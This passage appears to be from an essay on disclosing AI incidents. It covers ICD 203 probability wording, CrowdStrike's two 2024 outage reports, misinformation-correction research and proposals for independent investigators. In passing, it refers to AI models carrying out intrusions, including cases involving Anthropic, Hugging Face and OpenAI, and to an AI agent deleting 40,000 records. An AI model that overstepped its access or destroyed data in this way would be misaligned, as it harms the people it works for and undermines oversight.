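Likelihood describes how probable an event is, and confidence describes the basis for that judgment, including the amount and quality of the evidence, the reasoning, and how well the analysts understand the subject. ICD 203 forbids putting the two in the same sentence because readers may confuse them. For example, "We have high confidence that the environment probably caused the attack" breaks the rule. It would be better to write, "The environment probably caused the attack (about 75%). Our confidence in this estimate is low because we have read one transcript and have not re-run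 the model."

If a developer has to act now, it chooses what to do based on how likely each possible cause is. Its confidence in those estimates helps it decide whether to wait. An estimate based on little evidence is more likely to change when new evidence arrives, so further investigation is often more useful.

The probability terms are too coarse to use alone, so investigators should print the number beside the word. The developer's 20% is on the boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and a reader could take either phrase as a reason to ignore a defect that justifies spending 5.

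Several other parts of ICD 203 would suit an incident report. Analysts have to separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, assess plausible alternatives, and identify what new information would change their view. They also have to explain how a judgment differs from an earlier one, as Anthropic did when it revised its account of its models' intrusions. They must not avoid a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong, as a company would if it said only "we are still investigating" for two months.

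### CrowdStrike's two reports

CrowdStrike, a security company, followed something close to this procedure in 2024, after a failure in ordinary software. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, it sent out an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million crashed, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. By July 29, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

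CrowdStrike published its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) on July 24, five days after the outage, and its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) on August 6.

| Subject | Preliminary review, July 24 | Root-cause analysis, August 6 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A bug in the program that checks updates let faulty content through | Several faults combined: the update expected 21 inputs and the installed software supplied 20, that software lacked a safety check, and testing had a gap |
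| Installed software | It did not trigger the event | The mismatch had been there since a February release |
| Earlier tests | The new feature passed a stress test, and four earlier updates worked as expected | The tests and earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so they never exposed the fault |
| Repairs | A list of planned measures, without dates | Six findings, each with a fix that was complete or under way |

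The July preliminary review identified the trigger correctly but described the causes too narrowly. It said the event "was not triggered by Sensor Content", the part of the product that ships with the installed software. That was literally true, because the new update set off the crash. But the update could do so only because the installed software tried to read a 21st input that didn't exist. A customer who read the review could reasonably have concluded that the installed software was sound.

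CrowdStrike began repairs before it finished its full analysis. On the day of the outage, it developed a patch to catch mismatched inputs, and on July 25 it added the missing safety check. In the preliminary review, it also promised to send future updates to small groups of computers first. This would limit the damage from almost any faulty update, so the company didn't need to know exactly what had gone wrong with this one.

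The CrowdStrike outage is a precedent, but it was easier to investigate than most AI incidents. A crashed computer leaves a record of its memory, and the same faulty input reliably causes the same crash. CrowdStrike also held nearly all the evidence. Its August report covers code and testing well but includes little about management. For example, the sixth finding is that updates should go out in stages, but the report doesn't explain why they hadn't. CrowdStrike hired two outside companies to review its code, but it wrote the account of the causes itself.

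Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* described the July review as the preliminary findings of a lengthy investigation. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*, covering the same review, reported that the company had "confirmed" the faulty update as the root cause, two weeks before the root-cause analysis came out.

### Do provisional accounts harden?

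Such reports support a common objection to early disclosure, that people remember the first explanation and miss the word "preliminary". Psychologists have studied a closely related problem called the continued influence effect, in which people keep using information after someone has corrected it.

In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) showed 365 people a series of social media posts about a fire at a stationery warehouse. The posts suggested that oil paint and gas cylinders were to blame, and in three of the four versions a later post corrected this. When participants then answered open questions about the fire, those who had read a correction mentioned the paint and gas less often than those who had not. In standard experiments like this, though, people who read a correction often still mention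 the false cause more than people who never saw it.

The lasting effect of corrected misinformation seems to be small on average. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05 between correction and remaining belief. Zero would mean that corrections had removed the effect entirely.

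In a widely circulated 2023 analysis of 75 studies, Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the analysis had pooled how far a correction moved people away from the false claim with how much of the claim's influence remained. The analysis counted the remaining influence as negative, so an average near zero meant that the two effects roughly balanced, not that corrections did nothing.

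Chan and Albarracin (2025), replying to that criticism, defended the combined measure as a test of whether corrections eliminate a false belief. They also estimated the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), a modest but real improvement. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because studies in which corrections failed seem to be missing from the published literature. Both sides' figures therefore suggest that a correction helps but doesn't fully restore what people would have believed without the false information.

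How a company corrects itself can make a difference. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) found in three studies that giving people an alternative explanation consistently weakened the influence of the old one. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original claim, and worse when the claim has been repeated or the correction is delayed. The retailer's spokesperson should therefore be the one to withdraw the statement that the model malfunctioned, and should do so promptly. Explaining how the mistake arose may not help much. In the warehouse experiment, attributing the original claim to an error or a lie made no detectable difference compared with giving no reason.

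Publishing facts without causes may leave readers with a false explanation that is hard to correct. Rich and Zaragoza (2016), in *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, found that people hold on to a false cause more firmly when a report hints at it than when it states it. Pacific Standard's *The Danger of Impartial Reporting* describes their story of a theft from a home, in which one version named the owner's son as the culprit and another mentioned only that he was paying off gambling debts. Corrections worked much less well after the hint, and in a second experiment the hint was still harder to correct even when the correction offered another explanation.

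"An AI agent deleted 40,000 records" is a fact of this kind, because many readers will infer that the agent malfunctioned. Leaving out the agent would also mislead them. The retailer can reduce the problem by saying that the cause is unknown and publishing its competing explanations soon afterward, before readers settle on one of their own. This advice seems a sensible inference from the research, but these experiments did not test it on incident reports.

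The research also mostly concerns claims that someone later withdraws, while a provisional account warns readers from the start that it may change. Experiments on trust are more relevant to provisional accounts. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective. The others heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, and why nobody could be more precise. Both groups trusted the speaker equally until they learned that the true figure was nearer 40%. Trust then fell further, by 0.34 standard deviations, among people who had heard the single figure, even though 40% was also outside the range given to the other group.

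*When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, found a similar benefit among 800 people who read a health authority's statement that later proved wrong. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), explaining the uncertainty did not appear to harm trust. However, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports that information seemed less trustworthy with a vague admission of uncertainty than with a numerical range. So "about 80% likely, based on one transcript" is probably safer than "some uncertainty remains".

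These studies used invented announcements and measured reactions within minutes, and neither vaccine study measured whether people kept using the false claim. Together with the work on corrections, they weaken the objection but don't remove it. A labeled guess should do less harm than a confident one if it turns out to be wrong, but some of its effect remains after it is corrected, especially if it names a person who can't respond.

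### Disclosure, silence and outside investigators

The main reason to disclose early and revise the account openly is that other people may still be in danger. Other users of the retailer's connector need to know at once that deletions have become permanent, even if this turns out not to have contributed to the retailer's loss. The drawback for the company is that it has to issue corrections and take on legal risk.

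Staying silent until the findings are firm avoids spreading a false explanation, and it is clearly right for technical details that would help someone repeat an attack. But it works only if nobody else offers an explanation. After the strike on the school in Minab, critics and anonymous officials did so while the Pentagon withheld its findings. Silence can also become permanent. Trout and colleagues point to evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating proof of their own negligence. If containment is holding, a company can reasonably wait to discuss the cause, but successful containment is a poor reason not to disclose the incident itself.

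Outside investigators address a different problem, which is that a company may choose the explanation that suits it. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) compares AI companies to public companies, which can't audit their own accounts. It supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organizations to judge whether AI companies' safety frameworks are adequate. Such a review would be closer to an inspection than to an investigation of a particular incident.

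Other proposals deal with incidents directly. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies, Common Dreams reported. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) described a bill for a new board in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes an agency with some access to a model's internals, to speed up tests that otherwise rely on its inputs and outputs. The agency could also require companies to make changes based on its findings, but it would cover only extreme threats to national security.

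None of these bodies could contain an incident in its first hour, so whoever operates the system has to do that and make the first statement of facts. Outsiders can add more from the next stage on, when someone has to list possible explanations and choose tests, but they need copies of the evidence from the beginning. METR's investigators reached OpenAI more than two weeks after the intrusion and spent much of their time working out what was missing.

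The specialist panels that Trout and colleagues recommend could start sooner, because insurers would choose them before an incident happened. But the same report discusses policies that exclude losses caused by the underlying model, and an insurer with such a policy would save money if its investigators blamed the model. After a serious incident, the company and everyone harmed would need an investigator whose fee doesn't depend on the findings.
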